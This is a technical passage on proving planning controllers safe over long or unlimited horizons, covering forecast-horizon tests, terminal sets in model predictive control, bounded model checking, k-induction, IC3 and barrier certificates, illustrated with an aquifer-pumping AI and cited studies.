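The test solves the planning problem twice. One version requires the storage to end at the lowest level it can reach by then, and the other at the highest. Let $\underline{s}_H$ and $\overline{s}_H$ be the energy stored at the end of the decision horizon in the two solutions. Prat and colleagues prove that the planning horizon is a forecast horizon if and only if

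$$\underline{s}_H = \overline{s}_H$$

for some pair of optimal solutions. If several plans tie for best, one matching pair is enough.

The proof uses two extreme paths, which are the optimal paths to the highest and lowest storage levels reachable by the end of the planning horizon. Whatever happens to prices later, the best plan with no time limit must have a storage level between those two at the end of the planning horizon. Prat and colleagues show that for any such end level there is an optimal path that never goes above the high-end path, and one that never goes below the low-end path. If the two extreme paths meet at the end of the decision horizon, the level where they meet is optimal at that point regardless of later prices.

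For example, suppose a battery holds up to 2 units of energy and starts with 1. Its operator can buy or sell at most 1 unit an hour, and the battery loses no energy when charging or discharging. The price per unit is $5 in the first hour, $2 in the second and $1 in the third, and the operator has to decide only what to do in the first hour.

With a two-hour plan, the battery can end anywhere between empty and full. To end empty, it should sell its unit immediately for $5, leaving 0 units after the first hour. To end full, it should keep its unit through the first hour, leaving 1 unit, and then buy another for $2. Two hours is too short because the best first move still depends on how much charge the battery ends with.

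With a three-hour plan, the battery should still sell at once if it has to end empty. It should now also sell at once if it has to end full, because there is time to buy two units back for $3. Both plans leave 0 units in the battery after the first hour, so selling now is right whatever prices are from the fourth hour on.

Prat and colleagues applied the test to four simulated storage systems, using Danish electricity prices from September to December 2024 and a decision horizon of 24 hours. The two fast systems, which take about half a day to fill or empty, often needed a longer horizon than the 48 hours planners commonly use, and the two slow ones, which take about two days, always did. The longest horizon any system needed was 410 hours, or about 17 days.

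Planning too short a time ahead cost some systems far more than others:

| Storage system | Profit lost with a 2-day plan | Profit lost with a 5-day plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0.1% | 0% |
| Fast, inefficient | 6% | 0.1% |
| Slow | 10% | 0.2% |
| Slow, leaking | 49% | 0.2% |

A horizon that fails the test can still be good enough in practice. On one day, the slow, leaking system failed the test with a 90-hour plan. The worst-case bound on the loss was 2,400% of the profit, but the actual loss was zero.

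The required horizon is hard to guess without running the test. For one day in January 2024, the fast system needed a horizon of 88 hours. Rearranging the same later prices changed this to anywhere from 36 to 91 hours. The size and speed of the storage give a minimum, but the required horizon was usually much longer. Prat and colleagues recommend running the test on past data and choosing, for example, a horizon that would have been long enough on nearly all days.

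Sometimes no horizon is long enough to settle the first decision. Suppose a half-full battery can fill or empty completely in an hour, but loses 10% of the energy when charging and another 10% when discharging. The price is $100 now and $90 in every later hour. If the battery has to end empty, the operator should sell now. If it has to end full, the operator should keep the stored energy, because selling a unit now brings in $90 after losses and replacing it later costs $100. The two plans differ in the first hour however many hours they cover. A search for a sufficient horizon therefore needs a cut-off, and an operator who reaches it can still use the gap between the two answers to bound the possible loss.

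The theorem assumes that the price forecast within the planning horizon is correct and that the operator's own trades don't move the price. Its basic storage model can also switch from full charging to full discharging in one step, so it doesn't directly cover pumps that slow down gradually. Most importantly, a forecast horizon guarantees only that decisions are optimal for the objective, even if the objective leaves out a harm.

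### Why a longer horizon is not a proof for all time

The test supports conclusions about an unlimited future from a finite calculation because it covers every state in which the plan could end. An ordinary safety proof covers only the days up to its horizon, however long that horizon is.

An aquifer might start with 10,000 units instead of 1,000, with the same recharge, pumps and salt limit. If the operator pumps 10 units a day, the stock first drops below 400 on day 4,801, after more than 13 years. A ten-year proof succeeds for this aquifer, but it would also succeed for one with a recharge of 10 units a day, whose stock never falls. The operator can't tell the two apart from the result alone. A 20-year proof would distinguish them, but a larger draining aquifer would pass that too.

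To prove safety for all time, the verifier also needs a fact about what happens after the horizon. For the 20-day planner, that fact was that the pumps can always slow to the rate of recharge within its horizon and stay there. Without such a fact, extending the proof from ten years to twenty rules out failures in the second decade but not later ones.

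## Constraining the state left at the end of the horizon

Suppose the aquifer AI plans two days at a time, and the aquifer holds 405 units with the pumps running at 10 units a day. If the AI slows the pumps as fast as the rules allow, to 9.9, 9.8 and then 9.7, the stock falls to 403.1, 401.3 and then 399.6. If it doesn't slow them, the stock is 399 on the third day. Salt enters on the third day either way, but a two-day plan ends with the stock still above 400, so the planner accepts it.

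A terminal condition fixes this without a longer horizon. The planner accepts a plan only if it ends in a state from which the system can stay within its limits forever. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, describes the same problem for robots, whose plans can avoid every obstacle within the horizon and still end too fast and too close to the next one to brake or steer away.

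### Why a safe plan today means a safe plan tomorrow

A set of states $C$ is *control-invariant* if, from every state in it, at least one permitted action keeps the system in it:

$$x \in C \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a permitted action } u \text{ with } f(x,u) \in C,$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows action $u$ in state $x$. To serve as a *terminal set*, in which every plan must end, $C$ must also contain only states within the limits.

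A planner has *recursive feasibility* if, whenever it can find an acceptable plan today, it can also find one tomorrow. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) gives the standard proof that a control-invariant terminal set ensures this. The proof for a plan of $N$ days goes as follows.

1. Today's plan has $N$ actions. It stays within the limits throughout and ends in $C$.
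2. The AI carries out the first action. If the world model is exact, tomorrow begins in the state the plan predicted.
3. The other $N-1$ actions are still available tomorrow, and they lead to the same final state in $C$.
4. Because $C$ is control-invariant, some permitted action keeps the system in $C$ for one more day. Adding it to the end gives a plan of $N$ actions that again ends in $C$.

So there is at least one acceptable plan tomorrow and, by the same argument, on every later day. The AI can choose a better plan each day, provided that it also ends in $C$. The proof works for any $N$, even a single day.

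Fink also simulates what happens without a terminal set. An object must not move past position 10. It starts at position 7.3 with a speed of 10, and each step of full braking reduces its speed by 1, so it needs about ten steps to stop. The planner looks only five steps ahead. It finds an acceptable plan five times in a row, then fails to find one, and the program stops with an error. With a terminal set, the planner brakes fully from the start and always finds an acceptable plan.

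### The reserve the aquifer needs

The aquifer's terminal set uses the same reserve as the improved daily check, and a formula gives it for any pumping rate. Let $d$ be the amount by which daily pumping exceeds the recharge of 8 units. If the AI cuts the rate by 0.1 a day, the aquifer loses $d-0.1$ units on the first day, $d-0.2$ on the second, and so on down to 0.1. There are $10d-1$ such days with an average loss of $d/2$, so the total loss is

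$$L(d) = 0.5\,d\,(10d-1).$$

At 10 units a day, $d$ is 2 and the reserve is 19 units. At 9 units a day, $d$ is 1 and the reserve is 4.5 units. Doubling $d$ roughly quadruples the reserve, much as doubling a car's speed quadruples its braking distance.

A plan must therefore end with a stock of at least $400 + L(d)$, where $d$ is the excess on its last day. A plan that ends while pumping 10 units a day must leave at least 419, and one that ends at 8 or less must leave at least 400. The states that meet this requirement form a control-invariant set, because each cut of 0.1 lowers the required reserve by the amount of water lost that day. It is the largest such set, because slowing down as fast as possible loses the least water. The set depends on the pumping rate as well as the stock, so 405 units is enough at 9 units a day but not at 10.

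With this condition, even a two-day planner avoids the ten-day planner's mistake on day 291. If it started with 420 units and pumped 10 and then 9.9, it would end with 416.1 units, but the condition requires 417.1, so it has to start slowing the pumps that day. For a one-day plan, the terminal condition is the same as the improved daily check.

### Other ways to end a plan

The simplest terminal set contains only *resting states*, in which the system can stay put. For the aquifer, every plan must then end with the pumps at 8 or below. This constraint is safe and easy to verify, but it wastes capacity. A ten-day planner could never pump more than 8.9 units a day, even from a full aquifer, because it must be able to return to 8 by the tenth day.

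Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, measured this loss of performance on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting a ball or the ground. They ran each controller from 400 random starting positions. When plans had to end with the arm at rest, it never failed, but a combined measure of its distance from the target and effort was over 30% above the best achievable. With larger terminal sets learned by a neural network, the excess was about 15% to 18%, but some runs failed.

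A *terminal cost* assigns a cost to the final state instead of restricting it. Fink uses one to make the controller settle at its target, not to keep it within limits. Other rewards can always outweigh a terminal cost. If the planner earns $1 for each unit it pumps, valuing each unit left in the ground at $0.90 won't stop it from pumping. A penalty for ending outside the terminal set works better, since a large enough penalty makes the planner end inside whenever it can. When it can't, the planner carries on outside the set. The penalty was also the slowest option in the arm simulations, where a new plan was due every 5 milliseconds and the slowest 1% of computations took at least 7.8. With a hard terminal set, 99% of computations finished within about 4.2 milliseconds.

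Another option is to keep a *backup plan* and check it before every action. For the aquifer, the backup is to cut the rate by 0.1 a day until the rate reaches 8. The AI may do anything today that leaves the backup safe tomorrow. This allows a very small terminal set, because the backup only has to reach that set eventually. But the computer has to simulate the whole backup at every step, and if the main controller doesn't account for safety, the backup may take over so often that little work gets done.

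Backup plans suit neural networks because nothing has to be proved about the network itself. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), the controller stores a feasible plan and replaces it with the network's proposal only if the proposal is also feasible and at most slightly worse on the control objective. This preserves recursive feasibility whatever the network proposes. The guarantee still depends on a valid terminal set, and for two of the test systems, a quadcopter and a chain of masses, that set was checked only at sampled points.

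It is also possible to leave out the terminal condition and plan further ahead. Twenty days was enough for the aquifer, but for most systems nobody knows how long is long enough. Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, compared the two approaches on a simulated car driving around obstacles:

| Steps in the plan | Success without a terminal set | Success with one |
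| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80% | 100% |
| 20 | 90% | 100% |
| 40 | 98% | 99% |

Long plans also take longer to compute. In an epidemic simulation in *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (Talaei, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2026), a one-week plan took 1.9 seconds to compute and a ten-week plan took 130 seconds. That difference hardly matters for a weekly decision, but a robot arm's controller has only milliseconds to compute its next move.

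### Terminal sets that are only approximate

The aquifer's terminal set can be computed with one line of algebra, but for most systems nobody can compute the exact set. The standard numerical method builds a grid over the ranges of all the state variables, and Derajić puts its practical limit at about five or six variables. Wang and colleagues' car has four variables, and its grid had 3.75 million points. Their robot arm has twelve, so a grid with 50 points per variable would need about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ points.

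Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the set. In the 2026 study by Lunardi and colleagues, the network takes the arm's position and direction of movement and estimates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop safely. Generating the 600,000 training examples took about ten hours on a 32-core machine. The controller lowers the estimated speed by a safety margin.

If an approximate set includes states from which failure is unavoidable, a plan can end in one of them, so there is no safety guarantee. If the set is too small, every state in it is safe, but the set may no longer be control-invariant, and then recursive feasibility is lost.

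The aquifer provides an example of the second case. Suppose the operator simplifies the terminal condition to "end with at least 419 units", whatever the pumping rate. Every state that meets this condition is safe. But if the stock is exactly 419 and the pumps are at 10, the stock will fall below 419 tomorrow no matter what the AI does. A one-day planner then finds no acceptable plan, even though slowing the pumps would keep the salt out.

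The operator can still guarantee safety by specifying what happens when the planner cannot find an acceptable plan. The AI then follows its last acceptable plan to the end and slows the pumps to 8. Lunardi and colleagues call the equivalent for a robot a *safe abort*. It works if the approximate set lies inside the true one and the computer can calculate the stopping manoeuvre in time.

Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*, show that a plan can end in any known part of a control-invariant set, even if the rest of the set hasn't been computed. Their example is a car that can't stop. Once the car is far enough from a round obstacle to drive in a circle, it can circle safely forever, so a plan only has to keep it safe until it gets there. The horizon has to be long enough for the car to do so. By their formula,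 a car with a turning radius of 5 metres, a safety margin of 1 metre and a top speed of 10 metres a second needs at most 2.7 seconds, however large the obstacle.

*Receding-constraint control* is one of two newer methods that try to keep the planner from getting stuck. It tracks the latest step at which the current plan is inside the set, and it requires each new plan to be inside the set at that same step, which gets closer as time passes. A penalty also pushes the end of the plan back into the set. If the end gets there, the controller tracks that later step instead. If the tracked step arrives first, the controller aborts.

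With the simplified 419-unit rule, this works for the aquifer if the horizon is at least 39 days. Starting from 419 units and a pumping rate of 10, the AI slows the pumps to 8 by day 20, when the stock is exactly 400. It then keeps slowing them, so the aquifer refills and the stock is back at 419 on day 39.

In *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a simulated three-joint arm with a target close to the limit of one joint. The table shows how many of 100 runs broke a limit.

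| Controller | Failures, 2% safety margin | Failures, 10% safety margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No terminal condition | 31 | 31 |
| Penalty for ending outside the set | 31 | 31 |
| Hard terminal set, with abort | 22 | 9 |
| Receding constraint, with abort | 5 | 3 |

The penalty alone prevented no failures. The figures for the receding constraint are optimistic because they depend on the computer finding the stopping manoeuvre within one 5-millisecond step, but it took up to 80 milliseconds.

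*Parallel-constraint control* solves many versions of the planning problem at once, each requiring the arm to be inside the set at a different step, and uses the solution that puts the arm there at the latest step. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) reports 500 runs on a three-joint arm at each of several safety margins. The method failed in 13.4% of runs with a 2% margin and in 1.8% with a 15% margin. It completed more tasks than the receding constraint at every margin, but didn't consistently fail less often. The safe abort failed 91% of the time with the small margin and 37% with the large one. These rates make the abort a weak guarantee and suggest that the learned set still included many states from which the arm could not stop.

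The 2026 study solved the timing problem with stopping manoeuvres that took 1.7 milliseconds on average. Receding-constraint control then failed in under 2% of runs when the margin was above 30%.

It also corrected an error in the 2023 proof. The original proof required only that the system could return to the set from any state in it within $N$ steps, where $N$ is the length of the plan. But when the planner replans, it may choose a different point at which to enter the set, and returning from that point may take a different number of steps. The planner can therefore fail to find a return each time it replans. The corrected proof requires a single number of steps, no greater than $N$, that works for every state in the set. Nobody has shown that the learned sets meet this condition either, so the theorem doesn't cover the tested controllers.

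Some guarantees still hold in a weaker form under approximation. In *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026), a terminal set built from samples gives recursive feasibility only with a stated level of confidence. A smaller set makes the guarantee certain but leaves the planner fewer states to start from. Derajić's networks learn only how much to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the predicted safe set never includes the obstacle, however inaccurate the network is, but it can still include states from which a crash is unavoidable.

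When a proof is required, a small set known to be invariant, such as the resting states, is therefore a better choice than a larger learned one. Learned sets make more sense where an occasional failure is tolerable and the small set would reduce performance too much.

### What the world model has to get right

The second step of the proof assumes that tomorrow begins in the state the plan predicted. If the recharge is actually 7 units a day, pumping 10 units a day exceeds it by 3, and the reserve has to be $L(3) = 43.5$ units instead of 19. An aquifer with 419 units then lets in salt on the eighth day, even if the AI slows the pumps from the first day. The usual remedy is to calculate the reserve for the lowest recharge that could occur, which requires knowing that figure and pumping less in ordinary years.

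Talaei and colleagues' epidemic model shows how much a biological application has to assume. Their controller sets isolation rates in 14 Massachusetts counties so that infections decline at a required speed. The terminal set contains every state in which maximum isolation would make infections decline that fast, even at the highest possible transmission rate. This set is invariant because the number of people who can still catch the disease can only fall in the model. If immunity fades, or a new variant infects people who have recovered, that number can rise and the proof fails.

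Recursive feasibility also requires an exact forecast of transmission. The researchers offer a version that needs only valid upper bounds on transmission. It guarantees the decline over any finite period, but it doesn't give a single bound that holds for all time.

In the hardest test, a variant raises transmission by 80% on day 28, while each isolation rate can rise by only 0.2 a week, up to a maximum of 2. The controller's forecast included the variant before it appeared, so the controller was able to start tightening isolation two weeks early and keep infections falling. When the researchers replaced the required decline with a moderate penalty, the controller missed the target at 13 of 14 weekly decisions.

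However, the proof doesn't cover this test. It extends the old plan with a jump to maximum isolation, which the weekly limit forbids unless isolation is already close to the maximum. For the proof to apply, the terminal set would have to include the current isolation rate, just as the aquifer's includes the pumping rate.

Social harms often have no agreed model to start from. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system take over diagnosis and intends to return the work to its doctors if the system gets worse. A terminal condition would require that, at the end of every planning period, enough doctors can still diagnose patients without the system. To calculate how many doctors are enough, the hospital would need to know how fast their skills fade in the worst case and how long retraining takes.

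## Proving safety for all time instead of up to a bound

A terminal condition keeps a planner safe by requiring every plan to end in a state from which safe behaviour can continue forever. Many systems follow a fixed rule instead of making new plans, so the verifier has to show that no run of the rule ever breaks the limit. The simplest automatic method searches every run up to some length, while other methods cover runs of every length at once.

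### Searching every run up to a bound

Bounded model checking turns the question "can the system break the limit within $k$ steps?" into one formula. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then does the rest. Biere, Heljanko and colleagues (2006), in *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, describe the general method. For a limit $P$ on single states, the formula is

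$$I(s_0) \wedge T(s_0,s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k) \wedge \big(\neg P(s_0) \vee \dots \vee \neg P(s_k)\big),$$

where $I$ is true of the starting states and $T(s,s')$ is true if the system can go from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. Any values that satisfy the formula are a run that breaks the limit. If there are none, no run of $k$ steps or fewer breaks it.

With constant pumping of 10 units a day from the aquifer, a search finds no breach to depth 300 but finds one at depth 301. A more careful rule is to pump 10 until the stock falls below 420, then cut to 8 as fast as the pumps allow and stay there. This rule passes to depth 306 and fails on day 307. With a threshold of 421, the slowdown starts a day earlier and the salt stays out.

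| Day | Pumping, 420 rule | Stock, 420 rule | Pumping, 421 rule | Stock, 421 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 290 | 10 | 420 | 10 | 420 |
| 291 | 10 | 418 | 9.9 | 418.1 |
| 306 | 8.5 | 400 | 8.4 | 401.6 |
| 307 | 8.4 | 399.6 | 8.3 | 401.3 |
| 311 | 8 | 399 | 8 | 401 |

### When a bounded search is enough

Under the 421 rule, day 311 ends in the same state as day 310, so every later day will too. A search to depth 310 therefore settles the question for all time, at least for an aquifer that starts full and has a recharge of exactly 8. Such a bound is called a *completeness threshold*. If no run up to that length violates the property, no longer run does either.

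*Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) gives the system's *diameter* as the bound up to which a check must run to prove a limit on single states for all time. The diameter is the greatest distance between any two states, measured along the shortest route. The *recurrence diameter*, the length of the longest run that never visits a state twice, is also enough, because the shortest run to a violation never repeats a state. If it did, cutting out the loop would give a shorter run.

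These numbers can be very large. Suppose the AI can choose how much to pump, and the world model records stock and pumping in tenths of a unit, which gives about a million states. The AI can bring a full aquifer down to 400 units in 300 days. If it pumps 8.1 units a day, the same decline takes 6,000 days without repeating a state, so the recurrence diameter is at least 6,000 days. Each extra bit of memory in a computer system can double the number of states, so the worst-case threshold grows exponentially with the number of bits.

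Computing the threshold can be harder than the original problem. According to *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021), the recurrence diameter can be exponentially larger than the diameter, and finding it is NP-hard even given an explicit list of every state. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) notes that the calculation can take exponentially longer than the verification it is meant to help, but finds a use for it on small parts of a system.

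One short program adds 2 to a total $n$ times and checks that the total is always twice the number of additions. Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole (2017) point out in *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction for Fast Bug Detection* that $n$ can be any 32-bit number, so a bounded checker has to unroll the loop about 4.3 billion times to prove something a person can prove in one line.

A bounded search can sometimes prove safety for all time. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports diameters of only 1 to 8 for published synchronous distributed algorithms, in which many computers act in rounds. The diameter is the number of steps within which every reachable state can be reached, so a search to that depth that finds no violation is a complete proof.

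### A condition that every step preserves

An inductive invariant removes the need to search deep. It is a condition $\mathit{Inv}$ on states that meets three requirements, which Fan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-IC3*, write as

$$I \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}, \qquad \mathit{Inv} \wedge T \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}', \qquad \mathit{Inv} \Rightarrow P,$$

where $\mathit{Inv}'$ is the same condition on the next state. The condition is true at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies the limit. None of the three involves more than one step.

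The limit "stock is at least 400" is not an inductive invariant of the 421 rule. A stock of 401 with the pumps at 10 satisfies it, but the next day's stock is 399.1. The invariant has to include the reserve $L(d)$, the water lost while the pumps slow down from $d$ units above the recharge:

$$s \ge 400 + L(d).$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. The aquifer starts with 1,000 units, and the largest reserve it could need is 19. So the condition is true at the start.
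2. If the stock is 421 or more, the rule pumps 10, which leaves at least 419. That is exactly 400 plus the reserve for 10 units a day. If the stock is below 421 and the pumps are above 8, the rule cuts the excess to $d-0.1$. The stock falls by $d-0.1$, and so does the required reserve, since $L(d)-L(d-0.1)=d-0.1$. If the pumps are already at 8, nothing changes.
3. The reserve is never negative, so the stock is always at least 400.

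The same proof works for any aquifer that starts with at least 419 units, including one with a capacity of 10,000. With a threshold of 420, the proof fails at the second step because pumping 10 from exactly 420 leaves 418. The run reaches the state where the step fails on day 290, so the rule is unsafe. The failed step alone wouldn't prove this, since a run might never reach such a state.

### k-induction

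Finding an invariant usually takes some insight into the system. k-induction can sometimes do without it by assuming that the limit has held for several steps in a row instead of one. Gadelha, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond k-induction*, describe a version with three checks for each value of $k$:

1. The *base case* is a bounded search for a violation in the first $k$ steps.
2. The *forward condition* tests whether $k$ steps already cover every possible run, in which case the base case was a complete proof.
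3. The *inductive step* tests whether any $k$ consecutive safe states, wherever they occur, must lead to another safe state.

If the base case finds a violation, the system is unsafe. If either of the other checks succeeds, the system is safe. Otherwise the tool adds 1 to $k$ and tries again, until $k$ reaches a preset maximum.

With the 421 rule and the plain limit of 400 units, the inductive step succeeds at $k=20$, and nobody has to supply the formula for the reserve. If the first of 20 consecutive safe days under the rule ends with at least 421 units, any slowdown will start from at least 419, which is enough. If it ends with less, the pumps have been slowing ever since and are at 8.1 or lower by the twentieth day, so the next day loses no water.

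The method's weakness is that the inductive step also covers states the system never reaches. With a threshold of 420.5 instead of 421, the pumps behave exactly the same when the aquifer starts full, because the stock is always an even number until they start to slow. But the inductive step also covers a stock of 420.9, from which the pumps take 10 and leave too little. That stock could have come from 422.9, which could have come from 424.9, and so on up to 998.9. The inductive step therefore fails until $k$ reaches 310. In an aquifer with no maximum capacity, it would fail for every $k$. Adding the fact that any stock of 420.5 or more is an even number makes the reserve condition inductive.

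The method does well in practice. In SV-COMP (2026), an annual competition for software verifiers, the k-induction tool ESBMC-kind ranked second at checking whether C programs can reach an error.

### IC3

IC3, which hardware engineers use widely, builds an invariant piece by piece. It keeps a list of conditions called frames, and frame $i$ is true of every state the system can reach within $i$ steps. A frame may also include states that the system can't reach. The algorithm works as follows:

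1. Look in the last frame for a state that breaks the limit.
2. Look in the frame before it for a state that leads there, and continue backward. If this search arrives at a starting state, it has found a real violation.
3. If a state has no predecessor in the frame before, add a *lemma* that excludes it, preferably along with many similar states.
4. When no bad state remains, add another frame. If two neighbouring frames become identical, that frame is an inductive invariant and the proof is complete.

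For the 421 rule, one state to exclude has the pumps at 10 and the stock at 401. The pumps can run at 10 for a day only if the stock was at least 421 beforehand, so at least 419 always remains. IC3 could add the lemma "if the pumps are at 10, the stock is at least 419". The next lemma would be "if the pumps are at 9.9, the stock is at least 417.1". Nineteen such lemmas, together with the limit itself, are equivalent to the single formula $s \ge 400 + L(d)$.

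Whether IC3 finishes depends largely on how much each lemma excludes. Fan and colleagues give an example with two copies of a circuit that should always finish at the same time. A conventional tool derives the lemma that the first copy is not yet done, which is true after one step but not later. A better lemma is that both copies are at the same stage, which is true at every step.

### Barrier certificates

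Physical systems change continuously, so there is no next step to check. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state that is at most zero at the start and positive in every unsafe state. If $B$ also never rises from zero or below to a positive value, the system never becomes unsafe. One way to prove that $B$ never does this is to show that it never increases as the system moves.

Imagine that the aquifer's pumps can slow down continuously, at a rate of 0.1 units a day per day. Slowing from an excess of $d$ then uses $5d^2$ units of water, so a suitable function is

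$$B = 400 + 5d^2 - s.$$

At full rate, $d=2$ and $B = 420 - s$, which stays at or below zero until the stock reaches 420. The pumps then start to slow, and $B$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = 10d\,\frac{dd}{dt} - \frac{ds}{dt} = 10d \times (-0.1) + d = 0.$$

So $B$ stays at zero and the stock stops falling at exactly 400. In this model the 420 rule is safe forever, but it fails on day 307 if the controller acts once a day. The daily controller reads a stock of exactly 420, pumps for another full day and slows too late. A continuous-time proof covers a computer-controlled system only if it allows for the delay between readings.

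### Proving that something eventually happens

An invariant can't prove a liveness property, such as "the pumps eventually settle at 8", because a system can preserve an invariant forever without making progress. A liveness proof needs a *ranking function*, which measures the remaining distance to the goal. It must fall by at least 1 at every step until the goal and can never go below zero. For the 421 rule, the ranking function can be half the stock while the stock is at least 421, and the number of cuts still to make after that. It starts at 500 and falls by at least 1 a day, so the pumps reach 8 within 500 days.

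A counterexample to a liveness property is an infinite run on which the goal never happens. In a finite system, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal is enough, because the system can repeat that loop forever. Bounded model checking can find these loops. For example, the property "After the pumps slow down, the aquifer eventually refills" is false for the 421 rule. The counterexample is the 310-day run to a stock of 401, followed by a one-day loop.

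The loop idea also works for proofs. A verifier can save a copy of some state and show that the system never returns to it before reaching the goal. *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) describes methods of this kind, which turn a liveness property into a safety property of a larger system. Biere and colleagues point out that saving the copy doubles the number of state bits.

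### What randomness changes

Suppose the recharge is either 4 or 12 units each day, at random with equal probability, and the pumps always take 7. The aquifer gains 1 unit a day on average. But 201 days in a row with only 4 units of recharge would take even a full aquifer down to 397 units, low enough for salt to enter. Over unlimited time such a streak is certain to happen, so the probability that salt ever enters is 1, and no proof can show that the aquifer stays safe for all time.

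A guarantee for a limited time can still be very strong. Let $B$ be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most $c$ per step, then

$$P(\text{unsafe within } N \text{ steps}) \le B(s_0) + cN.$$

For this aquifer, $B(s) = 1.139^{\,400-s}$ works. A dry day removes 3 units and a wet day adds 5, so the expected value of $B$ falls slightly each day as long as there is room for the added water. Near the top, some of the water overflows, and this expected value can rise by about $3 \times 10^{-35}$ a day. Over a thousand years, the bound is below $2 \times 10^{-29}$. It grows with time only because of the overflow; with unlimited capacity, $c$ would be zero and a bound of about $10^{-34}$ would hold for all time.

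If the noise is unbounded, a single shock can push the system out of any bounded safe set. If the chance of such a shock always stays above some fixed positive minimum, the system will eventually leave the set whatever the controller does, so only a finite-time guarantee is possible.

An operator who wants to prove safety for all time has to assume a worst case for the recharge instead. If the recharge never falls below 4 units, the pumps must be able to slow to 4 units before the stock reaches 400, and the reserve needed at full rate rises from 19 units to 177.

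### How far these proofs reach today

Chip designs give the clearest measure, because verifiers compete on them under fixed conditions. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports what each tool solved with an hour per task on a 16-core machine. The safety tasks exclude any that every entrant solved within ten seconds.

| Tasks | Total | Proofs by the top tool | Violations it found | Unsettled |
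| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, single bits | 330 | 175 | 99 | 56 |
| Safety, with memory arrays | 310 | 110 | 55 | 145 |
| Liveness | 264 | 113 | 107 | 44 |

Users don't have to trust the tool that produced a proof. As *IC3-Evolve* (2026) explains, IC3 returns either a violation that anyone can replay or an invariant that a separate program can check. In the single-bit tracks, producing all the results took 900 hours and checking them took 33. Nine of the 992 submitted proof certificates were wrong.

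Software is harder to verify. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, tested verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs, allowing 15 minutes of processor time for each. One established verifier, CPAchecker, earned 61% of the available points for finding violations and 43% of those for proofs. The scoring weights categories and deducts 32 points for each wrong proof, so these percentages aren't shares of tasks solved. In the category closest to real software, which includes Linux drivers, CPAchecker earned only 21% of the points.

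AI can now find some of the lemmas that conventional tools miss. Fan and colleagues connected GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to an IC3 tool that checks every lemma the model proposes, so a bad proposal can waste time but can't produce a false proof. On 14 hardware tasks, most of them chosen because conventional tools struggle with them, the system completed 10 proofs within an hour each. Two other tools completed 5 each, and a third completed none.

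The model can also define new quantities to track. In one example, two counters vary, but their sum is always 8 while a control signal is on. Without this ability, the system ran out of time on one of the 10 tasks. The four failures were all processor designs. In one, the model kept confusing values from different instructions, and the researchers suggest adding variables that record past values. Fourteen tasks are too few to establish a general success rate, but the division of labour is promising because the safety of the result doesn't depend on the model.

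Neural controllers are harder to prove safe because the inductive step has to hold for every state the network might receive. Learned terminal sets often lack such a proof. It is easier to verify a check placed around the network. With the improved daily check, the aquifer proof holds whatever the network proposes. Networks can also help to find proofs. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) uses a network as the ranking function for a chip design, and a solver checks it with a query about a single step.

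No method can settle every case, because even termination is undecidable for programs in general, as are some specification languages that add up quantities over time.

### Bounded checks as bug finders

A bounded search is often the best first step. According to Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, a developer using a bounded checker for C programs such as CBMC needs to specify little more than the bounds and the properties to check. An unbounded proof can require a detailed understanding of why the program works. When a bounded search finds a violation, it also returns the run that caused it, usually the shortest one. For the 420 rule, that run shows the operator the extra day of pumping on day 291.

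The result of a bounded search depends heavily on the bound. One of the 2017 test programs from Gadelha and colleagues is 20 lines long and has a bug that appears at step 1,024. The standard k-induction method took 43 minutes to find it. A search that stopped at step 1,000 would have reported no violation.

A bounded claim should therefore include the property, the world model, the starting states, the bound and, if the search also limited the size of the inputs, as Reinhard notes these tools do, that limit. For the 420 rule, an accurate claim is: "With a recharge of exactly 8 units a day and a full aquifer at the start, the stock stays at or above 400 for the first 306 days. We have not checked later days." The word "safe" should appear without a bound only when the search reached a completeness threshold or someone proved an invariant. When k-induction reaches its maximum $k$ without an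 answer, the version by Gadelha and colleagues returns "unknown", which means only that there is no violation up to that depth.

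## Writing limits on totals and long-run averages

The methods for proving safety for all time work on conditions that are true or false of a single state, such as "the stock is at least 400". A yearly cap on pumping isn't such a condition, because today's pumping rate and water level don't show how much the AI has taken since January. The basic remedy is to add the year's running total to the state.

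### Adding the running total to the state

Suppose each step $t$ has a cost $c_t$, such as water taken or a dose of radiation, and the total must never exceed $B$. The modeller adds a variable $z$ that starts at zero and follows

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + c_t.$$

The limit on the total is now the condition $z_t \le B$ at every step. This is an ordinary safety property, so invariants, bounded searches and IC3 work on it as they do on the water level. For the clinic whose patients may have at most 20 scans, $z$ is the number of scans a patient has had so far, and the check blocks the twenty-first.

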